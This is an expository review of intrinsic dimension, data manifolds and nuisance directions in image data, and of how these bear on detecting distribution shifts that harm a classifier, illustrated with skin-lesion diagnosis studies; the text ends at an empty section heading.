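# Low-dimensional structure in input data and the detection of shifts that matter to a model

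## Input dimensions, nuisance directions and kinds of shift

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, using parameters fitted to labelled examples. Developers usually estimate its accuracy on examples held back from the same collection, and the estimate holds for later inputs only if they come from the same distribution. Later inputs often come from a different one, and researchers call this difference a distribution shift. How much the pixels of an image change is a poor guide to whether a shift will ruin the classifier's predictions or leave them intact. Much of the reason is geometric. An image consists of many thousands of numbers, but real images vary in far fewer ways than those numbers could, and a trained model responds to only some of those ways.

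Skin-lesion photographs, for example, differ from clinic to clinic in camera, lighting and patients. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026) developed a classifier on 11,259 images taken through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that doctors hold to the skin. The classifier uses the image and some clinical data about the patient to choose among four diagnoses: basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), melanoma, nevus (an ordinary mole) and benign keratosis. It was right on 82% of held-back dermatoscope images and 66% of 1,376 smartphone photographs.

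More than the camera changed between the two collections. Most of the dermatoscope images belong to a dataset that *BenchMD* (2023) traces to Austria and Australia, while the smartphone photographs came from hospitals in Brazil. Moles made up 70% of the dermatoscope images and 18% of the smartphone photographs, while basal cell carcinoma made up 5% and 61% respectively. *Mitigating the Influence of Domain Shift in Skin Lesion Classification* (Chamarthi, Maron and colleagues, 2023) lists further causes of shift: view angle, room lighting, how the doctor positions the dermatoscope, the patient's age and the lesion's place on the body.

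### Dimensions and the data manifold

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. This count is its ambient dimension, and the photograph is a single point in a space with 150,528 axes. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) notes that most points in such a space are meaningless noise. Drawing the numbers at random almost always produces static rather than a recognisable image, such as one of a mole.

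Slowly turning up the lamp over one mole changes nearly all the numbers in its image together, so the point traces a curve. Tilting the camera as well spreads the curve into a surface. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the data vary near a given point, so it is 1 for the curve and 2 for the surface. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface that the data lie near. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013) gives objects under changing light and camera view as a standard example, and attributes the low dimension to constraints from physical laws.

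The hypothesis that natural images in general lie near such a manifold is controversial, according to *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021). Two observations support the hypothesis. Small changes to any image, such as to its contrast or brightness, produce close neighbours, and randomly drawn pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture.

The manifold is also curved. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) observes that the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image; averaging images of two moles, for example, produces a double exposure. Curvature affects principal component analysis (PCA), a common tool that finds the perpendicular directions along which the data spread most and describes each data point by its position along the first few. PCA works well on data near a flat subspace, but it overestimates the dimension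 of curved data. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, but PCA needs two directions to represent it.

A dataset's intrinsic dimension can also vary from one part to another. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that commonly used image datasets lie on disconnected pieces of differing dimension, so "the manifold" is often shorthand for a union of several. The measured dimension also depends on scale, as *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a work on particle collisions, illustrates. From far enough away, a whole dataset looks like a point, with dimension zero. Closer up, the surface becomes visible, and closer still, noise raises the apparent dimension. In a photograph, the noise would come from the sensor, which jitters each pixel more or less independently.

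### Relevant, nuisance and off-manifold directions

Brighter lighting and a new ragged border both change a photograph of a mole, but only the border should change the diagnosis. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define this distinction using an oracle $o$, which gives the correct answer for any input. A change $\Delta x$ to an input $x$ is semantic if $o(x + \Delta x) \neq o(x)$ and a nuisance if $o(x + \Delta x) = o(x)$. A relevant direction is therefore one in which a change alters the correct answer, and a nuisance direction is one in which the data vary without altering it.

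Skin-lesion archives contain a lot of nuisance variation. *Federated generative prompt learning with vision foundation models* sorted a public archive of 25,331 images by artefact and used 4,732 clean images, 8,970 with hair, 4,609 with dark corners, 3,550 with gel bubbles and 1,158 with a ruler. Computer rendering can isolate a single nuisance. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) rendered skin with a fixed melanin content and varied only the lighting, and found that some methods of estimating skin colour gave answers that depended substantially on the light.

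*Visual Representations* (2014) stresses that what counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Lighting is irrelevant to a diagnosis but essential to a program that corrects exposure. What counts can also depend on the definition. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a variable $n$ a nuisance for a task $y$ if the mutual information $I(y;n)$ is zero, meaning that knowing $n$ does not reduce uncertainty about $y$. A ruler beside a mole never changes the diagnosis, so it is a nuisance by the oracle's standard. But if doctors at a clinic mostly use a ruler when a mole worries them, the ruler is informative about melanoma in that clinic's photographs, and it fails Achille and Soatto's test. A classifier can then improve its training accuracy by relying on the ruler and make errors at a clinic that measures every mole.

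The separation can also break down within a single image. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* presents a model designed to keep lesion features and artefacts apart, but the part reserved for artefacts still contained some diagnostic information. The paper predicts that this leakage will be worst where an artefact overlaps the lesion, as when hairs lie across a melanoma.

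Off-manifold directions are those in which the training data hardly vary. Examples include random speckle and, if no training photograph contains it, coloured ink on the skin (*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) covers tests with such marks). Shifts in these directions may or may not change the correct answer. For example, a disease absent from the training set changes the diagnosis, but speckle does not.

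A model's own sensitivities, the directions in which its output actually moves, need not match any of these. Training does push them towards the relevant directions. In experiments with objects pasted into images, the authors of *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024) found that networks grew more sensitive to the objects as these became more relevant to the task, and began to grow invariant to objects that were present but irrelevant. Achille and Soatto supply a reason. Let $z$ be a network's internal representation of an image $x$, and suppose that $z$ retains everything in $x$ that bears on the answer $y$. Then for any nuisance $n$ that reaches $z$ only through the image,

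$$I(z;n) \le I(z;x) - I(x;y).$$

The right-hand side is the information $z$ holds about the image beyond what the answer requires. A network that discards this extra information also discards information about the nuisances.

Real networks are only partly insensitive to nuisances, and they can also miss changes that matter to the task. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, tested a melanoma classifier that matched dermatologists on standard benchmarks. Its verdict differed between photographs of the same lesion for 24 of the 79 lesions with repeat photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the opposite fault using an invertible network, which allows an image to be reconstructed from the network's internal variables. They combined the variables that determine the output for one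 image with all the remaining variables from another, and reconstructed an image from the mixture. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities, over 1,000 categories, as the first. There is even less reason to expect a model's sensitivity to match what matters to the task along off-manifold directions, because the training data barely constrain what the model does there.

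### Changed inputs, changed predictions and lost accuracy

Under covariate shift, the distribution $P(X)$ of inputs changes, while $P(Y \mid X)$, the relation between an input $X$ and its correct answer $Y$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then applied to cartoons. A new lamp in the clinic also causes covariate shift. Under label shift, the mix of answers $P(Y)$ changes, while $P(X \mid Y)$, the appearance of each category, stays the same. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) calls a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ concept shift.

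Real shifts are seldom of a single kind. Shakir and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the changed disease mix by repeatedly drawing 52 images of each diagnosis from each collection. They scored the classifier by macro-F1, an average over diagnoses that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. The gap between dermatoscope and smartphone images shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8. The disease mix therefore accounts for perhaps a quarter of the loss, and the rest comes from some combination of camera, lighting, patients and other differences.

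Knowing the type of shift does not settle whether it does damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, therefore propose to sort shifts by their effect on the model. Let the risk $R(f)$ be the expected loss of model $f$, for instance its error rate. A shift is harmful if

$$R_{\text{new}}(f) > R_{\text{train}}(f) + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

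where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is a tolerance that the user states in advance, and benign otherwise. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply the same inequality to the model's average risk since deployment.

A detector may be testing whether the inputs changed, whether the predictions changed, or whether accuracy fell. Most combinations of these changes are possible.

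Inputs can change without changing the model's output or the correct label. Young and colleagues rotated and flipped photographs of 101 lesions and altered their brightness and contrast. The model's classification never changed for 85 of the lesions. The diagnoses had not changed either, so the model's accuracy on those 85 was unaffected.

Inputs and predictions can both change without a loss of accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas give an example in a unit square, where the label depends, with a little noise, on whether a point lies within half a unit of one corner. Training points are spread evenly over the square, and later points crowd towards that corner. The labelling rule stays the same, so a model that has learned it still separates the classes well. But ignoring the noise, the share of points it classifies as near the corner rises from about 20% to about 48%. The crowding also brings more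 points close to the boundary, where noise makes some labels unpredictable, so even this shift is benign only relative to a tolerance. Accuracy can also stay the same when predictions on individual images change. Young and colleagues saw some predictions change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, which leaves accuracy unchanged if the two balance.

A fixed, deterministic model gives the same output for the same input, so the distribution of its predictions can change only if the distribution of its inputs changes.

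When the inputs and predictions stay the same, accuracy can fall only through concept shift. For example, if dermatologists redraw the line between an atypical mole and an early melanoma, a model will make the same predictions on the same photographs, but some of those predictions will now be wrong. A detector that looks only at inputs or predictions can't detect this change. Accuracy can also fall when the inputs change but the predictions don't, because the model is insensitive to a direction that affects the correct label. The reconstructed pictures of Jacobsen and colleagues are an extreme case.

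A summary measure of accuracy can hold steady while error rates rise. The F1 score, for example, combines precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) with sensitivity (the share of true cases found). For basal cell carcinoma, it barely changed between Shakir and colleagues' two collections, from 76.5% to 77.3%, although sensitivity fell from 79% to 65%. Precision rose from 74% to 96% because the disease was much more common in the second collection, even though the classifier wrongly diagnosed it in a larger share of the other lesions.

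### Single inputs and batches

Some detectors judge one input at a time. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe the usual set-up, the detector computes a score for the input and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), that is, from a distribution other than the training distribution, or in-distribution (ID). Many scores use the network's feature space, the space of its internal activations, usually those of the last hidden layer. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from a mean after dividing each direction by the data's spread along it. For a feature vector $h(x)$, the mean $\mu_c$ of class $c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features, its square is

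$$d_c(x)^2 = (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c),$$

and the detector takes the smallest value over all classes. A small step in a direction where training features hardly vary therefore counts for as much as a large step in a direction where they vary widely. A change that the network's features do not register counts for nothing.

Two numbers usually summarise such a detector. The AUROC is the probability that it scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random ID one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The false-positive rate is the share of ID inputs that it wrongly flags, often measured at the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. Shakir and colleagues tested three scores, all computed from the classifier's outputs, on 362 images of conditions outside its four diagnoses, and found AUROCs of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar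 conditions, each score also flagged about 97% of the familiar ones, so none of the three is usable as an alarm.

Other detectors work on batches. A two-sample test compares a batch of training data with a batch of new data and measures how surprising the difference between them would be if both came from the same distribution. It can detect shifts that no single image reveals. One photograph of a basal cell carcinoma is not unusual, since the training data contain hundreds, but a month in which 61% of patients have one, compared with 5% in training, is very unusual. However, one bizarre photograph among thousands will barely change the result of a batch test.

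A batch test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will almost certainly raise one within a few months if a clinic runs it every day on new patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this with a sequential test, which bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

Their test needs correct labels for at least some of the new inputs. These are expensive for skin lesions because, as Chamarthi and colleagues note, a reliable label takes a biopsy. Zhang and colleagues need fewer correct labels because they use a model to label most of the new data, then correct its bias with a small set of true labels. The test in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) uses no labels for the new inputs. It checks whether models that all do well on the training distribution disagree on the new inputs.

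## How many dimensions image data occupy

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021), by Pope and colleagues, made the first broad attempt to measure how many dimensions image data occupy. Its highest estimate for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was 43, although each photograph is represented by 150,528 numbers. Later methods have produced much higher estimates for other image datasets. Much of the disagreement comes from how the methods estimate dimension.

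### Estimating dimension from distances

Pope and colleagues used a method Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel proposed in 2004. It estimates dimension from how fast a point's number of neighbours grows with distance. If points lie evenly along a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of points inside. On a surface, it quadruples the number, and in $d$ dimensions it multiplies it by $2^d$.

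Let $T_j$ be the distance from an image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour in the dataset, computed from the pixel values. Suppose that the data near $x$ spread evenly over a flat piece of dimension $d$. Each of the $k-1$ neighbours closer than the $k$-th then lies within distance $r$ with probability $(r/T_k)^d$, so its distance has probability density $d\,r^{d-1}/T_k^d$. Multiplying the densities of the observed distances and taking the logarithm gives

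$$\ell(d) = (k-1)\log d + (d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log T_j - (k-1)\,d\,\log T_k.$$

The estimate is the value of $d$ that makes the observed distances most probable. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for $d$ gives

$$\hat m_k(x) = \frac{k-1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\left(\log T_k - \log T_j\right)}.$$

For example, let $k=3$ and let the neighbours lie at distances 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. The logarithm of the largest distance exceeds the logarithms of the other two by 0.223 and 0.105. These differences sum to 0.328, so the estimate is 2/0.328, or about 6. Neighbours at 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 would give an estimate of about 1.2. In many dimensions the neighbours lie at similar distances, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface.

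An estimate from one image is unreliable. In the first example, moving the two nearer neighbours outwards by 0.05 raises the estimate from 6.1 to 9.4. Pope and colleagues therefore averaged the reciprocals $1/\hat m_k(x)$ over the dataset and inverted the result. Averaging the estimates themselves would give twice the true dimension on ideal data with $k=3$.

### Generated images and real datasets

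Nobody knows the true dimension of a collection of photographs, so Pope and colleagues first tested the method on generated images. They used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that turns a list of 128 random numbers into an image, and set all but a few of the numbers to zero. The dimension of the resulting images can be no higher than the number of inputs left free, because the network cannot add dimensions. With ten free inputs, the estimates for images of basenji dogs settled around 10.

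The estimates were less accurate in a wider test on 10,000 basenji pictures. At $k=20$, the estimate was 11.8 for 8 free numbers, 19.0 for 16, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. It was too high for 8 and 16, and nearly the same for 64 and 128. Some of the free numbers may hardly affect the picture, which would make the true dimension lower than their count and could explain the low estimates. That explanation does not apply to another experiment, in which Pope and colleagues added random noise with 2,560 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The noisy images had at least 2,560 dimensions, but the estimates were 136 at $k=3$ and 197 at $k=5$.

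They attribute the shortfall to a lack of samples. For example, if 10,000 points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball of radius 1, the point nearest the centre is about $10{,}000^{-1/d}$ from it. That distance is 0.01 in two dimensions, 0.4 in ten and 0.93 in 128. In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours are almost as far away as all the other points, so a neighbourhood of radius $r$ takes in the bends and edges of the data, where the number of neighbours no longer grows as $r^d$.

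For the real datasets at $k=20$, the estimated dimension was 13 for MNIST's handwritten digits (784 numbers per image), 26 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 numbers) and 43 for ImageNet. At $k=3$, the estimates were 7, 13 and 26. The order of the seven datasets barely changed with $k$, although CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, moved up as $k$ grew.

### Dimension, image size and training data

Pope and colleagues also tested whether dimension affects how many examples a classifier needs. They trained networks to tell generated images of basenjis from generated images of beagles. The images were 32 by 32 pixels and had 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers. Networks needed more training images to reach a given error when the images had more free numbers. The researchers then kept 128 free numbers and resized the images to between 16 and 256 pixels a side, which varied the ambient dimension from 768 to 196,608.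 The number of training images needed hardly changed.

The relationship was less consistent for real images. Pairs of classes were taken from MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with all images shrunk to the same size. Learning to tell two classes apart mostly took more training images when the estimated dimension was higher. But some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and the curves for SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimated dimensions would suggest, so other properties of the data evidently matter too.

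In *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) repeated the design with models that generate images instead of classifying them. Because they consider the dimension of natural images difficult to estimate directly, they used BigGAN pictures with 10 or 100 free numbers. They scored the models by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. Models trained on the 10-dimensional pictures scored better at every sample size from 1,000 to 10,000. Part of the gap may come from the score, because each FID computation used only 256 generated images, and a sample that small represents a more varied set less well.

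Their theory supports the same conclusion. The error of the learned distribution shrinks at worst roughly as $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ training images, where $d$ is a version of intrinsic dimension. Halving this bound takes $2^d$ times as many images, which is about a thousand times as many for $d=10$ and nearly nine trillion for $d=43$. If $d$ were $150{,}528$, learning would require far more images than anyone could collect.

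However, low dimension alone does not make learning easy. Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, construct a one-dimensional curve of limited curvature that winds through exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. They prove that some simple functions on this curve take exponentially many steps to learn for any algorithm that works from approximate averages over the data, a class that covers most gradient-based training. Learning is hard here because the curve is so long. If a manifold's total volume is modest, a reasonable number of samples can cover it, and a learner can estimate the function elsewhere from the nearest sample. In their experiments, 1,000 examples were enough on a 10-dimensional sphere whatever the ambient dimension, but training on the winding curve failed once the ambient dimension was large.

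### Why the estimates disagree

A newer way of estimating dimension uses a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from images. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (Font-Quer Roset, Mohan and Scaife, 2025) describes the method, which Stanczuk and colleagues devised. It adds a little noise to many copies of one image. If the noise is small enough, the network's correction to each copy points back to the data manifold at right angles to it, and together the corrections span the off-manifold directions. A standard matrix computation on the corrections gives a list of values, from largest to smallest, and the number of values before a sharp drop is the number of off-manifold directions. Subtracting this number from the ambient dimension gives the intrinsic dimension. For example, an MNIST image with 718 off-manifold directions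 has intrinsic dimension 784 − 718 = 66.

Pope and colleagues estimated 13 dimensions for MNIST as a whole, but Stanczuk and colleagues got 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, as Font-Quer Roset and colleagues report. Kiani and colleagues followed Stanczuk and colleagues' method closely and also got 66 for the 1s, but 104 for the 9s, so the method does not always give consistent results. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, their estimates ran from 125 for sneakers to 596 for pullovers, which is barely low-dimensional for images with only 784 pixels.

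*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) compares eight older and newer methods, none of which uses a diffusion model. One of its tests used 6,742 MNIST images of the digit 1. The table gives some of its results and the diffusion estimate of Kiani and colleagues.

| Method | What it measures | Estimate for the digit 1 |
|---|---|---|
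| Levina and Bickel's method | Growth in the number of neighbours with distance | 9.0 |
| Wasserstein | How fast random samples grow alike as they get larger | 9.5 |
| TwoNN | Ratio of the distances to the two nearest neighbours | 13.0 |
| Local PCA | Number of directions with appreciable spread in a neighbourhood | 15.4 |
| Diffusion model | Directions of the corrections to noisy copies | 66 |
| CA-PCA | Local PCA with an adjustment for curvature | 84.7 |

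The choice of estimator can change both a dataset's estimated dimension and how datasets rank by dimension. Pope and colleagues tried three estimators besides their own and got values of 7, 11 and 96 for CIFAR-10. TwoNN gave a higher estimate for MNIST's digits than for CIFAR-10's photographs.

Accuracy on simulated data is little help in choosing a method for real images. On 500 points from a 20-dimensional sphere, Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux got estimates of 20.7 from CA-PCA and 13.5 from Levina and Bickel's method. But CA-PCA gave the most extreme values on real images. They suggest that small spreads in a great many pixel directions add up and distort its estimates. Noise raised the estimates of all eight methods, and more data did not fix this. It is hard to choose a neighbourhood size with noisy data because the noise obscures the manifold's shape in a small neighbourhood, and the manifold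 is no longer flat in a large one.

Much of the gap between neighbour distances and diffusion models is probably a matter of scale. Suppose that images vary by about one unit in each of 10 directions and by a tenth of a unit in each of 50 others. The squared distance between two images is then proportional to $10 \times 1 + 50 \times 0.01 = 10.5$, and the 50 small directions contribute less than 5% of it. Unless the dataset is extremely dense, an estimate from neighbour distances will be near 10. A diffusion model working with noise well below a tenth of a unit should register all 60. Some of the extra directions may be real variation, such as the texture of a pen stroke, and others may be noise from the camera or scanner. Font-Quer Roset and colleagues conclude that neighbour distances severely underestimate dimension, but they also suspect that noise contributes to their own high diffusion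 estimates for images of radio galaxies. (Their estimates were higher for galaxies unlike those in a labelled reference set, so local dimension is a possible signal of OOD images.)

The figure of 43 for ImageNet is therefore closer to the number of ways of varying that dominate the distances between photographs as far apart as ImageNet's than to a count of all the ways photographs vary. Smaller variations can still matter to the task. For example, a slight irregularity in a mole's border may hardly affect pixel distances and still change the diagnosis. Even on the high estimates, most of these datasets vary in far fewer ways than their images have pixels, although the pullovers fit this claim less well. The experiments with generated pictures also show that dimension affects how much training data is needed, and this result doesn't depend on an estimator because the researchers controlled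 the number of free inputs themselves.

### Several manifolds instead of one

A single dimension estimate for a dataset also hides differences within it. Brown found that image datasets form disconnected pieces of different dimensions. Separate experiments support the claims that the pieces are disconnected and that their dimensions differ.

The evidence for disconnection comes from a limitation of common generative networks, which transform a connected set of random inputs continuously and so can produce only a connected set of images. If the real images form separate pieces, a single network has to generate some images that belong to none of them, such as a blend of a 2 and an 8. Using a separate network for each class avoids this problem and, with the same total computation, improved the FID from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random instead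 made both scores worse, so the gain did not come merely from having more networks.

Results on the other datasets were less clear. On SVHN, a random split did at least as well as a split by class, although the split by class did better with a second type of network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, separate networks did worse, and Brown suspects that 500 images per class are too few. Better scores are in any case indirect evidence, and some classes, such as 1s and 7s, may be connected.

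Brown estimated the dimension of each class separately, using the same neighbour-distance estimator as Pope and colleagues. The estimates varied widely between classes in every dataset except SVHN. They varied much less between random subsets of one class, so chance does not explain the differences between classes. On CIFAR-100, classifiers were less accurate on classes of higher dimension, but the correlation was only about −0.24 to −0.27, so dimension accounts for 6% or 7% of the variation in accuracy.

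Pooling classes can produce a dimension estimate that is far from the dimension of any one class. Brown generated two sets of golden retriever pictures, with estimated dimensions of 22 and 3, and the estimate for the combined set was 5. The estimator averages reciprocals, and $2/(1/22 + 1/3)$ is about 5.3, so low-dimensional classes sharply lower the estimate for a whole dataset. A detector that used the combined estimate throughout would be wrong for both sets.

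### Tests that reject the manifold hypothesis

All these estimators return a number whether or not the data lie on a manifold. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces a test that can reject the hypothesis that they do. An earlier test, in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, could not be used in practice because it left key constants unspecified. Robinson and colleagues applied their test to language models, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token by a learned list of numbers called its embedding.

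The test counts how many embeddings lie within a given radius of a token. Near a point on a manifold, the logarithm of the count rises linearly with the logarithm of the radius, and the slope is the dimension. A statistically significant change in slope is evidence against the hypothesis that the embeddings lie on a manifold. A looser version of the hypothesis allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, as it would for a garden hose, which is two-dimensional up close and nearly one-dimensional from a distance. A rise in slope is evidence against both versions.

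The test rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma 7B's 32,016, 40 of Mistral 7B's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia 6.9B's 50,254. It rejected the looser version at a handful of tokens in the first three models and at none in Pythia. The manifold hypothesis was rejected at only about one token in a thousand, but a manifold has to be regular everywhere, so one genuine exception is enough to rule it out. Failure to reject the hypothesis at the remaining tokens does not show that their neighbourhoods are regular.

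The test's weak point is curvature, because on a sharply bent manifold a large enough ball reaches a second fold and the number of points inside it jumps. Robinson and colleagues therefore tested only radii below a limit, which they set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A rejection may mean that the embeddings are irregular near a token, or only that they bend more sharply than the limit allows. Robinson and colleagues also predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will get less stable answers, but they did not test this.

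This result does not refute the manifold hypothesis for images, because photographs, unlike tokens, can vary continuously. But the dimension of token embeddings shows the same dependence on scale. The median in GPT-2 was 389 at small radii and 14 at larger ones, and in Mistral 7B it was 48 and 6.

In *A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning*, Martinez, Tang and Lin (2026) cite Brown's results and these rejections as reasons to adopt a more general model, a union of manifolds that may cross. Where a curve passes through a surface, the crossing point has no single dimension. Diffusion-based estimators work when the manifolds are far enough apart but perform poorly where they cross.

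### Nuisance directions within the manifold

Even a correct dimension does not determine which changes matter to a task. The ISOMAP face images, a common test set for dimension estimators, illustrate this. They are 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels, so the ambient dimension is 4,096. The camera position varies in two ways and the lighting in one, so the expected intrinsic dimension is 3. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux computed estimates ranging from 3.5 with TwoNN to 25.7 with CA-PCA, and got 4.3 with Levina and Bickel's method.

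If a program has to recognise the sculpture among others, all three directions are nuisance directions. Lighting becomes relevant for a program that has to report where the lamp is, although the images, the manifold and its dimension are the same.

If the lamp stays on the left in all later pictures, each of them still lies on the manifold. The first program can ignore the change, and the second should report "left" far more often and be right.

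Nuisance directions increase the amount of training data a network needs. Pope and colleagues took images of letters in various fonts and applied up to four kinds of transformation (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing). The estimated dimension at $k=5$ was 3.2 with no transformations and 9.4 with all four. The number of training images a network needed rose roughly in step with the dimension, even though the transformations left every letter's identity unchanged.

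## Why a shift can leave predictions unchanged: two models with known relevant directions

Rotating or shearing a letter doesn't change which letter it is, but it may change a network's output, depending on how the output responds to movement in each direction. This is hard to study in photographs because nobody can list their relevant directions. Those directions are known in two simpler models. In one, five of ten inputs determine the outcome. In the other, a small network learns from data that lie in a known subspace.

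### Directions that do not affect the output

Suppose that a model has the form

$$f(x) = g(Ax),$$

where $x$ has $d$ coordinates, $A$ is a matrix with $k$ rows and $g$ is any function of the $k$ numbers in $Ax$. The input affects the output only through those $k$ numbers. If a shift $\delta$ satisfies $A\delta = 0$, then

$$f(x+\delta) = g(Ax + A\delta) = g(Ax) = f(x),$$

however large $\delta$ is. With 1,000 coordinates and $k=5$, the shifts that $A$ maps to zero fill a subspace of at least 995 dimensions. A detector that compares raw inputs could therefore report an enormous change when no prediction has moved. Accuracy is unaffected too, provided that $A$ keeps everything that determines the correct answer.

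Few models have exactly this form, but any smooth model is nearly linear close to a given input. Its Jacobian $J(x)$ is the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input coordinate, and for a small shift

$$f(x+\delta) \approx f(x) + J(x)\,\delta.$$

The change in the output is approximately the Jacobian times the shift, though the approximation gets worse as the shift grows. For $f(x)=g(Ax)$, the chain rule makes $J(x)$ the Jacobian of $g$ at $Ax$ times $A$, so $J(x)$ also maps the 995 ignored directions to zero. In general, the Jacobian differs from one input to another, so a direction that hardly affects the output for one image may affect it strongly for the next. A classifier's output can also change without changing the diagnosis, for example when the probability of melanoma falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

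Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, use the same approximation to compare a model's responses to noise along the data manifold and noise perpendicular to it (off-manifold noise). They add very small random noise to an input and split it into these two parts. The off-manifold part's share of the mean squared change in the output equals the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length, where the gradient is the row of the Jacobian for a single output. A model is therefore insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradients lie nearly along the manifold.

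They also prove that an ideal classifier, which computes the exact probability of each class, has no gradient along nuisances that carry no information about the class, so it would respond only to relevant directions. The background is such a nuisance when cats and dogs appear in front of the same range of scenes. But the probabilities are undefined off the manifold, where no image of any class occurs, so the proof has to assume a distribution there. The data don't determine how even an ideal classifier should respond to directions that leave the manifold.

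### Random directions in a high-dimensional space

A shift may have little effect even if it is not entirely within the ignored subspace. Suppose the model's output is linear, $w \cdot x$. A shift of length 1 in the direction of $w$ changes the output by $\lVert w\rVert$. A shift of length 1 in a random direction changes it by $\lVert w\rVert$ times the shift's component along $w$. The squares of the shift's $d$ components sum to 1 and, by symmetry, each averages $1/d$, so a typical component has size $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 1,000 dimensions, a random shift therefore typically changes the output by about 3% as much as a shift of the same length along $w$.

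The comparison assumes changes of equal length. Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every coordinate has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the two square roots cancel and the output moves by about $\sigma\lVert w\rVert$. Speckle over a photograph of 150,528 numbers has a length of about $388\sigma$ but moves a linear output only as much as an aligned change of length $\sigma$.

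*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Frossard and Fawzi, 2015) derives this factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers. It compares random noise with an adversarial perturbation, the smallest change that alters the predicted class. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries between classes are nearly flat. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) covers further kinds of random noise.

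The 2016 paper also treats an intermediate case, in which changes are restricted to a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. The smallest change in that subspace that alters the classification is about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest one in the whole space. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the factor is only 10. Fawzi and colleagues checked the prediction on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each. At $m = d/100$, the average measured factors were between 4% and 10% above the predicted 10. In another test, they limited the change to combinations of faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", which made $d/m$ about 228. They found a combination too faint to see that changed a network's classification to "pineapple".

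A clinic's new lamp changes the pixels together, in a direction in which real images vary, and a trained network may well respond to that direction. Such a change is neither random nor worst-case. If the shift and the model's gradient lie in the same 40-dimensional subspace but are otherwise unrelated, their typical alignment is $1/\sqrt{40}$, or 0.16, five times the figure for 1,000 dimensions. The random-direction calculation is therefore a reasonable guide to sensor noise but understates the effect of shifts along the manifold.

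### How irrelevant coordinates weaken a test

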